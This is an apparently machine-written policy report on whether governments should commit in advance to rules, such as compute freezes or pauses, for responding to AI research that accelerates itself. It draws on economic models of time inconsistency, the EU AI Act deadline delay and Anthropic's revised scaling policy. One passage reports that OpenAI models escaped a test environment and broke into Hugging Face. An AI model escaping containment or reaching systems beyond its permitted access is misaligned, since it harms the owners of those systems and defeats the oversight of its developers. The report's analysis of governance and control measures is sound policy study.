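# Rules versus discretion in committing governments in advance to a response to AI self-acceleration

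## What it means to commit in advance to a response to self-accelerating AI

AI self-acceleration is faster progress in artificial intelligence caused by AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hand most of their programming, and a growing part of their research, to their own models. It is uncertain whether this will make progress much faster. If it does, AI could change faster than governments usually respond, because an agency usually studies a problem and a legislature debates it before a law takes effect some years later. Governments could instead decide part of their response now and carry it out when specified evidence appears.

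Economists and lawyers describe the choice of whether to commit in advance as one between rules and discretion. A rule requires officials to act in a stated way in stated circumstances, while discretion lets them judge the case when it arises. Central bankers, finance ministries and drafters of emergency laws have argued over it for decades, and much of the evidence on how advance commitments work in practice comes from their experience.

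### How AI research could speed itself up

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how AI could accelerate its own development in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that add to it further. Software matters most in the near term, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

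A feedback loop of this kind need not run away. Better computer chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. Each discovery leaves harder problems behind, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Economists measure this balance by the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain that doubling the research input multiplies the quality of the software by 2^r, so quality doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

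Once AI does all of the research, better software also means more research labour. Progress then slows over time if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research labour, λ is the extra output from extra labour, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Full automation makes E proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

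Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent credible interval stays above 1 only for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if the averages held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times its present pace after about 17 months.

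Besides diminishing returns, which r already includes, Chan and colleagues name other obstacles that could hinder self-acceleration. These are shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Limited computing power lowers the estimates above the most. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if those need scarce machines, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting to use them. Ho and Whitfill allow for this with a standard production function that gives computing power a weight of two thirds. The effective return then falls to a third of its former value, which puts all their estimates below 1. It is uncertain whether the weight would stay that high, since researchers may learn to get more out of small experiments.

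All of this concerns a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them write that they find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might make an acceleration die out, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

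### Why the preparation has to come first

By Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would run at nearly three times its present pace about a year after full automation, and at ten times about five months later. Even if a legislature started work on the first day and passed a law within the year, most of the acceleration would happen while the responsible agency was still hiring. Legislatures may well take longer, and bottlenecks may slow progress more than these figures assume, but even a much slower acceleration would leave little time for the usual study, debate and enactment. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks comes in. Their suggestions include ways to pause particular automated research workloads in a data centre, tools for verifying that companies keep to an agreed pace, and limits on how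 far capabilities may rise within a given period.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, warns that if serious harm occurs before anyone has a plan, politicians under public pressure may rush into crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres.

Many of the people who build these systems have also asked for preparation. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. In the text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories say they see a real risk that capabilities will grow beyond human ability to understand or control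 the resulting systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it. They asked a government because a company that stops alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. The request came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may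 have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The five parts of a commitment

IFP called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many different policies. The criticism is fair, because a government could support the statement and still not know what it would do in an emergency. A month earlier, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had written in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Adding the quantity to measure and the action to take gives five parts: an indicator, a trigger, a decision-maker, a response and an exit.

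From here on, this report uses an invented law as its example. Under this law, every large AI company must report each quarter what share of its research tasks AI systems complete without step-by-step human direction. If the share exceeds 60 percent in two consecutive quarters, the company may not increase the computing power it uses for automated research. A technology regulator determines whether this condition holds. The limit ends when an outside auditor certifies that the company can monitor its automated researchers. The 60 percent threshold is arbitrary (Anthropic's figure for a roughly comparable quantity was 26 percent in August 2026).

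The indicator in this law is the reported share, which a government can collect without committing to any response. The trigger is the condition, stated in advance, that starts or permits the response once it is met. Here, the condition is a reported share of more than 60 percent for two quarters. Choosing the trigger is harder than choosing the indicator. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research becomes self-amplifying when the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, which need not happen at any particular level of capability. By the same logic, a company could pass 60 percent without accelerating, or could accelerate at 40 percent.

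The decision-maker is whoever judges whether the condition holds and, where the law leaves a choice, decides how to respond. AI companies have already had trouble with this. Many have adopted "if-then commitments", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nolan reports, several outside experts believed that OpenAI might have crossed the threshold its own policy calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had, and nobody outside the company was in a position to establish that the pause was due. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that disputes over whether a party has crossed a threshold can block joint action,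 as they have in climate negotiations. They argue that states need to know well beforehand who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise.

The response in the example is a freeze on computing power for automated research, but other responses could be gentler. IFP would have the government encourage companies to shift staff and machines from the riskiest automated research to safety work or the wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

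The exit is the condition that ends the response. Drafters can easily forget it because it isn't needed until the emergency is under way. Without an exit, a limit that legislators meant to be temporary stays in force until enough of them vote to remove it, which may be long after the acceleration has stopped. In the model just described, rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification without government action.

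### Three ways to divide the decision

Governments can assign these parts in different ways. An automatic statutory trigger is a legal provision that puts the response into effect once the stated condition holds, with no further decision on whether to respond. A standby authority is a power that the legislature enacts in advance but that takes effect only when a named official makes a finding and activates it. Under executive discretion, the executive chooses whether, when and how to act, using general powers not written for the case.

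| Design | What the legislature settles beforehand | What remains to decide later | What happens when a company reports 65 percent for a second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic statutory trigger | The trigger and the response | Whether the reported figure is correct | The freeze begins on the date fixed in the law |
| Standby authority | The power, its limits and the finding that an official must make | Whether to make the finding and use the power | The freeze begins only if the regulator makes the finding and issues an order |
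| Executive discretion | Nothing specific to the case | Whether to act, when, how and under which general law | The president or minister looks for an existing power that reaches the company, or does nothing |

Even the automatic design needs people to define a research task, count the tasks and hear the company's objections, such as a claim that half of them were trivial. But once a regulator concludes that the figure is 65 percent, they have no further choice. Under a standby authority, the same regulator could accept the figure and still decline to act, perhaps because a rival abroad is close behind. Executive discretion needs no new legislation, and governments already use it on AI. In the summer of 2026, the US administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls, which Congress had not designed to slow AI research.

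Some proposals look more binding than they are. IFP recommends that a government body set thresholds for automated research, and calls this an "if-then" approach. But crossing a threshold would prompt officials only to consider shifting resources, and IFP adds that nobody has to follow the guidelines exactly. However exact the thresholds are, the executive would still have discretion over the response, with a plan prepared in advance. That plan may still be very useful, since it would provide at least draft answers to Mengesha and colleagues' questions about who acts and with what resources.

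### Precision, fixed responses and reversibility

Critics who call a rule "rigid" may mean that its trigger is precise, that its response is fixed, or that nobody can undo it. A law can have any one of these features without the others.

Precision is a property of the trigger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over "red lines", limits that, if crossed, should bring a large response from developers or governments. One difficulty was that the more exact a line is, the less closely it matches the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, but it is only a proxy for the runaway process people fear. The 60 percent trigger in the invented law has this weakness. A trigger worded as "a dangerous acceleration of AI research" would be closer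 to what people fear, but would leave the regulator and the company to argue about what it means.

Whether to fix the response is a separate choice from whether to fix the trigger. The law could keep its exact 60 percent trigger and let the regulator take any measures it considers necessary above that figure, or it could combine the vague trigger with a mandatory freeze. Chan and colleagues give one reason to limit the government's discretion over the response: a badly designed mechanism could let the government slow research at every company except a favoured one. But officials must apply a fixed response even if computing power turns out to be the wrong thing to limit.

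Reversibility is how easily the whole commitment can be undone. A legislature can repeal even an exact, automatic law the week after passing it, unless something prevents the repeal, and it can also make a loose discretionary power very hard to take back. Several of the objections that Field and colleagues recorded are about reversibility, although the speakers were objecting to thresholds themselves. One researcher expected any threshold set early to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another thought fixed lines too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. These are good reasons to let somebody revise the 60 percent threshold, and the law could require a yearly review while keeping the trigger automatic between reviews. But a threshold that a simple majority can revise is also open to lobbying, and a company at 58 percent would have a strong reason to argue for 70.

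## Time inconsistency, or why a sound plan is abandoned when the moment comes

A government may abandon an advance commitment even if nobody has lobbied it, its officials are honest and well informed, and the danger has turned out exactly as they predicted. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

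Economists who favoured rules long had trouble with a simple objection. If a rule prescribes a good policy, officials with discretion can adopt the same policy and remain free to change it later. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) notes, discretion therefore seemed to dominate any rule. Milton Friedman had defended rules on the ground that officials know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott (1977) changed the debate in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with an argument that holds even if officials know both exactly and the government isn't selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the time-inconsistency problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

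### Houses on a flood plain

In Kydland and Prescott's example, a river floods part of a valley so often that the country would be better off if nobody lived there. Once people live there, however, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build any. If people believed this, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they can predict what the government will do once the houses exist, so they build in the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government is right to protect the houses at that point, but the country ends up paying for dams it wouldn't have needed if people had believed the announcement.

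The problem arises because people act before the government does and base their actions on what they expect it to do. In a simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period proof, W is the welfare of society, x is what people decide first and g is what the government does afterwards. When the time comes, x is already fixed, so an official picks the g at which a small change no longer improves welfare, ∂W/∂g = 0. Beforehand, the g that people expect still affects x, so the best plan satisfies ∂W/∂g + (∂W/∂x)(dx/dg) = 0. These conditions agree only if the extra term is zero, which means either that people would have acted the same way whatever they expected of the government or that their actions make no difference to welfare.

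Taxes on savings have the same structure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics, describes a government that can tax wages and income from capital. Before people save, the government wants to promise a moderate tax on capital, because a heavy one would discourage saving. Once they have saved, a tax on capital can no longer discourage them, but a tax on wages still discourages work, so the government does best to take all the capital income before taxing wages. Savers foresee this and save nothing, so the whole tax burden falls on wages.

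Governments do sometimes overcome the problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, yet Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose withdrawing patent protection at that point. People readily see that inventors need to expect a reward. In the flood plain, the government has a simpler remedy. It can ban building there, and then it no longer has to convince anyone that it would let their houses flood.

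### Why a central bank would break a promise that people believe

The best-known application is to inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, started from a central bank that dislikes both unemployment and inflation. Their second paper, Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, uses a simpler formula for the loss that the bank tries to keep low:

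L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. When workers and employers have agreed wages in advance, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and reduces unemployment. It also shrinks the real value of public debt. US debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon calculated that each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

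A bank with discretion sets inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as given. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at the rate aπ and benefit at the rate b, and the bank stops where the two are equal, at π = b/a. People can do this calculation too, so they expect b/a from the start. Because inflation then surprises no one, the second term, which is the benefit, is zero, and the country is left with the harm from inflation, ½a(b/a)² = b²/2a.

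Now suppose the bank can bind itself to a rule before people form their expectations. People will expect whatever inflation rate it chooses, so no choice can surprise them. Its best choice is then zero inflation, and the loss is zero.

If people believe in zero inflation but nothing holds the bank to it, the bank's best choice is b/a again. This time it does come as a surprise, and the loss is b²/2a − b²/a = −b²/2a, which is a gain. With a = 1 and b = 2, the formula gives these results:

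| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no commitment) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 (a rule they believe) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (a rule they believe) | 2 | −2 |
| 2 (a rule they do not believe) | 0 | 4 |

The rule is fragile because once people trust the bank to follow it, the bank is tempted to break it. Doing so cuts the loss from 0 to −2, and in this model the public shares in that gain. But people who know this will not trust an unenforced promise, so the country ends up with a loss of 2. The last row is even worse, because a bank that keeps its word when nobody believes it causes a recession.

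Telling such a bank to be stricter does not help. Barro and Gordon compare it to advising firms to produce more from the same inputs, since the bank is already doing the best it can given the expectations it faces. Changing the arrangement under which it decides could help. This reasoning later became an argument for central bank independence.

Kydland and Prescott would deny officials discretion, though not because they think officials are "stupid or evil". They prefer rules simple enough that everyone can see when an official departs from them. They also suggest that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. People would then have time to adjust before the rules applied, and Congress could not exploit decisions people had already made.

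A similar delay on amendments would make the hypothetical law with the 60 percent trigger very hard to abandon. At the pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, a repeal passed during the acceleration would take effect too late to stop the freeze. But the delay would also keep any mistake in the law in place for two years. Kydland and Prescott would allow quicker changes in emergencies. That exception is sensible for monetary policy, but a dangerous acceleration is also an emergency, so here the exception would let a government abandon the law just when it was meant to apply.

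### A halt that nobody prepares for

A promise to halt automated AI research could fail in the same way as the promise not to build dams. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a halt would avoid harm worth 60 and would cost society 30 if AI companies have prepared for it and 100 if they have not. Preparation might mean keeping enough human researchers to maintain the systems, and being able to stop automated research without shutting down services that hospitals and banks rely on. Preparing takes some effort, but little enough to leave out of the calculation.

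The best plan is for the companies to prepare and the government to halt the research, with a loss of 30. But the companies move first. If they are unprepared when the danger arrives, halting the research would mean a loss of 100 and letting it continue would mean a loss of 60, so the government lets it continue. The companies can foresee this and would rather not be halted, so they do not prepare. The loss is then 60 instead of 30, although no official has made a mistake.

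Now suppose a law forces the government to halt no matter how large the loss. Staying unprepared no longer protects the companies from a halt, so they prepare in order to lose less from it. The government never has to bear the loss of 100, provided the companies believe that it would.

Once the companies have prepared, the government also has no reason to back out, since a halt then causes a loss of 30 and avoids a loss of 60. This makes the AI commitment easier to keep than the inflation rule, which the bank is most tempted to break when people believe it. The greater danger is a law that binds the government but doesn't convince the companies. The government would then have to order a halt at a loss of 100, when with discretion it would have lost only 60. If p is the probability that the companies believe the law and prepare, the expected loss is 30p + 100(1 − p). This is below 60 only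 if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. If the probability is lower, the commitment could be worse than none.

The example treats the companies as if they acted together. With many independent companies, each might take the government's decision as given, and two outcomes would be possible. In one, each company expects the others to stay unprepared, so it expects no halt and does nothing. In the other, each expects the others to prepare, so it expects a halt and prepares too. An announcement alone might then bring about the second, better outcome. But the companies would prefer the outcome with no halt, and there are few enough leading developers that they might settle on it without a formal agreement.

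A government could also make preparation for a halt compulsory, following the example of the ban on building in the flood plain. Officials would then choose to halt without a prior commitment, because a halt would do less damage than it prevented. This works only if inspectors can tell real preparation from a plan on paper.

### Other reasons to abandon a plan

A government that promised a halt may decide against it because it has learned something new, not because of time inconsistency. If tests show that the harm would be 20 rather than 60, even a well-prepared halt at a cost of 30 is not worth ordering. Anyone who had known this beforehand would have written an exception into the plan, and a government that had bound itself to halt regardless would do more harm than good.

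A commitment can allow for such news if its drafters can describe in advance what news would count. In the flood example, the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that forbids relief in all circumstances from one that prescribes different responses to different circumstances. Barro and Gordon work out a rule of the second kind, for a case where the benefit of surprise inflation, b, varies and people form their expectations before they know it. With a still at 1 and b averaging 2, a bank with discretion chooses inflation of 3 if b turns out to be 3, while the ideal rule prescribes 1. If b is 1, discretion gives 1 and the rule gives −1. Inflation responds to the news equally in both cases, but its average is 2 points lower under the rule. Their earlier paper accordingly defines a rule by whether it commits the policymaker, not by whether it is simple.

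Officials may also abandon a sound plan because they are short-sighted. A minister with an election next month may give too much weight to the immediate drawbacks of a halt and too little to a harm that is two years away. Kydland and Prescott's result does not depend on short-sightedness, since the officials in their model consider all future effects. The Royal Swedish Academy contrasts their work with research on saving that began with Robert Strotz in 1956, in which people's preferences change over time.

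Short-sightedness can also justify binding oneself, and a law that takes the decision away from a short-sighted minister does some good even if no company has heard of it. In the halt example, by contrast, the whole benefit of the commitment comes from companies preparing for it, so it would be useless or worse if they had not heard of it.

Finally, voters may have elected a different government, one that cares less about the harm or more about the cost. In that case two groups of people disagree and one has replaced the other, but neither has been inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott assume a goal that everybody shares and that stays the same, so their argument gives no reason why the old majority's view should prevail. Still, if the companies expect an election to bring in a government that will let them carry on, they have less reason to prepare under this one.

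### Whom a commitment binds

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster took his model of self-binding from Homer. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Verbeek (2007) gives Elster's definition, which is that a person commits herself by acting now in a way that removes some of her later options. Elster writes in *Ulysses Revisited* that most people in everyday life prefer more options to fewer, so this is an unusual thing to want.

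Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story the answer is fairly easy, since the earlier Ulysses was calm and had good information about the danger. The question would be harder if a minister refused to order a halt. He may have given in to pressure, or he may know something the legislators did not know when they wrote the law.

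Many writers have applied Elster's idea to constitutions, treating them as a way for a people to protect itself from its own predictable mistakes. The comparison is much older than Elster. In his later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes Spinoza's remark that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, yet even the kings could not repeal an established law. But by then Elster had come to doubt that constitutions mainly bind the people who write them.

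In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his 2000 book, Elster credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind about self-binding in politics. Seip had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* contains the further objection that a people needs some rule for making collective decisions before it can have a will to bind. Elster's later essay *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2009) concludes that self-binding and binding others each describe part of what happens when legislatures write constitutions.

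Seip's remark fits the invented AI law rather well. Most legislators who vote for it would never have to decide whether to freeze a company's computing power. They would bind a regulator, later ministers, the companies and perhaps a future majority that disagrees with them. Some might vote for the law because the freeze would hurt a company they dislike.

A group can have good reasons to limit its own power. Kydland and Prescott imagine a country where workers are the majority and could confiscate the capitalists' wealth. The workers might rationally choose a constitution that forbids this, because people who expect to keep their wealth save more, and the extra investment raises wages. To justify an AI commitment in the same way, its supporters would have to show that the people it restrains will themselves be better off because companies expect it to hold.

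### Reputation instead of law

Without a binding law, a government might still keep its word to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon's second paper models this as a repeated interaction between the central bank and the public. People trust the bank's announced rule as long as inflation in the previous period was what they expected. If the bank breaks the rule, they expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the rule again.

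With a = 1 and b = 2, breaking the zero-inflation rule immediately lowers the bank's loss from 0 to −2, a gain of 2. It also raises the next period's loss from 0 to 2. If the bank gives the next period a weight of q, where q is below 1, that penalty is worth only 2q today, less than the gain. The threat of losing its reputation therefore cannot keep the bank at zero inflation.

It can support a less ambitious promise, because a bank that already allows some inflation gains less from a surprise. The lowest inflation rate people can believe is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). If q is 0.9, this is about 0.1, close to the rate under the ideal rule. If q is 0.5, it is about 0.67, and if q is 0, it is 2, the same as under discretion.

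The value of q depends on whether there will be a next time. Barro and Gordon treat a chance that the game will end as a reason to give the future less weight. If everyone knows which period is the last, reputation does not restrain the bank at all in their model. The bank has nothing to lose by cheating in the last period, so nobody trusts it then. It therefore has no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

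A government may face the decision to halt AI research only once. In the halt example, a government that halts unprepared companies for the sake of its reputation loses 100 instead of 60. In any later acceleration, companies would expect a halt and prepare for it, so the loss would be 30 instead of 60. The government would need at least two later accelerations to make up the extra loss of 40, even if it cared about the future as much as the present. If the first acceleration does lasting damage or changes who controls the technology, there may never be a comparable second one.

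Even when decisions recur, Barro and Gordon's earlier paper calls reputation a "fragile approximation" to an enforced rule. When people cannot observe policy directly, officials can blame bad results on something else, or declare that a discredited regime is over and ask for trust again. An AI regulator could similarly say that a company's figures were unreliable and that the trigger was never met.

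Reputation may work better if companies are unsure what kind of government they face. Barro and Gordon cite work by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts in which people learn about a player's preferences from its behaviour. In such models, reputation can survive even when everyone knows the game will end. But companies would still need earlier decisions to learn from, which a government could provide by punishing late reports or by ordering short freezes when they would do little harm. In Barro and Gordon's model with changing circumstances, the central bank likewise builds credibility in calm periods, when doing so requires little sacrifice, and draws on it in emergencies. However, companies might reasonably doubt that a government willing to fine them for a late report would also accept a loss of 100 to keep its word.

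## Whether the time-inconsistency argument holds for AI

Applied to AI, the argument for committing in advance has five premises:

1. Governments today would want a restraint applied if AI self-acceleration became dangerous.
2. When the danger arrives, the reasons to put the restraint off grow stronger. They include revenue, military advantage, fear of rivals and dependence on the companies.
3. Companies foresee this and do not prepare.
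4. A legal device can make it more costly to put the restraint off.
5. The commitment gains more than its rigidity loses.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, although a government might still have other reasons to commit.

### Whether governments want a restraint at all

The present US government gives little sign of wanting to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Donald Trump played down the idea the next day. In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) report that he accepted a need for some regulation but named none, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reports that Congress is divided and inactive.

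Voters are more worried. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the same poll only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well.

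The time-inconsistency argument applies to a government that wants a restraint but doubts it will follow through. If voters want the restraint and their government does not, officials who later refuse to order a halt will be doing what they said all along. A law that forced them to act might still be a good one, but the time-inconsistency argument would not be a reason to pass it.

### How the European Union moved its deadline

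The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It gave companies until 2 August 2026, or a year later for some products, to meet its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as documentation and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

The legislators gave practical reasons. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The legislators argued that this made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the original date was no longer justified. In the recitals, they cite "experience gathered" from the parts of the Act already in force and insist that the level of protection stays the same.

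The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that began the process, also referred to competitiveness and lighter regulation. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and The Left in the Parliament said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several other groups complained that the changes did not go far enough.

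The missing standards were a real problem, but governments had caused part of it by setting up their authorities late. They learned largely that they were unprepared, which the time-inconsistency argument predicts when people doubt that a deadline will hold. Ordinary slowness would have produced the same result, and the official reasons do not show which was the cause.

The Commission had first proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. If the original Act had contained that condition, a delay would have been part of the plan, but a government that wanted more time could have gained it just by letting the standards run late. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

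### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is closer to self-acceleration, though it concerns a company rather than a government. From September 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 took effect and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

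Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

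In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that over two and a half years, capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

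The ambiguity of the tests is new information and a good reason to rewrite a threshold. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The trouble with rivals was not really new information. Anthropic writes that it recognised in 2023 that later safeguards would probably be beyond any one company, and that it hoped governments would help by the time they were needed. That help did not come, so circumstances did change, but in a way Anthropic had known was possible.

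Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. When the party that made a promise also judges what it has learned since, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the promise because of what it learned or because it gave in to pressure.

Both retreats came before the commitment had required any sacrifice. The EU's duties had not begun, and Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". So the temptation to defer may be strong well before the danger arrives. But neither case shows what happens after that. The EU's high-risk duties concern matters such as bias and poor accuracy, and public alarm about these did not grow to offset the rising cost of compliance. In a dangerous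 acceleration, fear would probably grow as stopping meant giving up more.

### When the pressure runs the other way

US opinion already leans towards restraint. In the late September 2026 poll that Labow describes, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent in February, before that summer's incidents. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

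Respondents could say that AI moves too fast without giving anything up, and nobody asked them how much income or military advantage they would trade for a halt. Ortutay and Sanders note that about half of adults also want the government to give high priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Still, the view that AI moves too fast could push a government into doing too much after a serious accident, and the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that the government can act quickly when it wants to.

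A ban on AI data centres, the crude measure IFP warns against, would slow dangerous research but also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

A commitment can also limit this kind of mistake if it sets a maximum response as well as a minimum. If the invented law with the 60 percent trigger forbade the regulator from going beyond the freeze on automated research, a hospital could keep using AI from the same data centre. A frightened legislature could still pass a harsher law, but opponents could object that a narrower measure was already in force.

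But the possibility of overreaction weakens premise 3. Companies that think a panicked government might shut them down have a reason to prepare even without a law, though they may instead lobby or move machines abroad.

### What companies expect and what a law adds

There is little direct evidence about whether companies are preparing for a halt. Their leaders have called for a slowdown, but that doesn't show the companies could stop automated research safely. Anthropic's new policy includes some useful work, such as keeping records of all its critical AI development and searching them for signs of trouble, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments".

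The EU's postponement shows how a government can give companies a reason to wait. Moving the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027 gave sixteen more months to companies that had done nothing, even though others had already spent money to be ready for the first date. Under the law's grace period, a company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The postponement therefore also gave companies longer to bring exempt systems to market. They may reasonably wonder whether the new date will hold.

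Even so, the law was harder to change than a company's policy. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and it took effect in late July, after more than eight months of public argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer for the policy can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. After version 3.0, Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy by 26 May.

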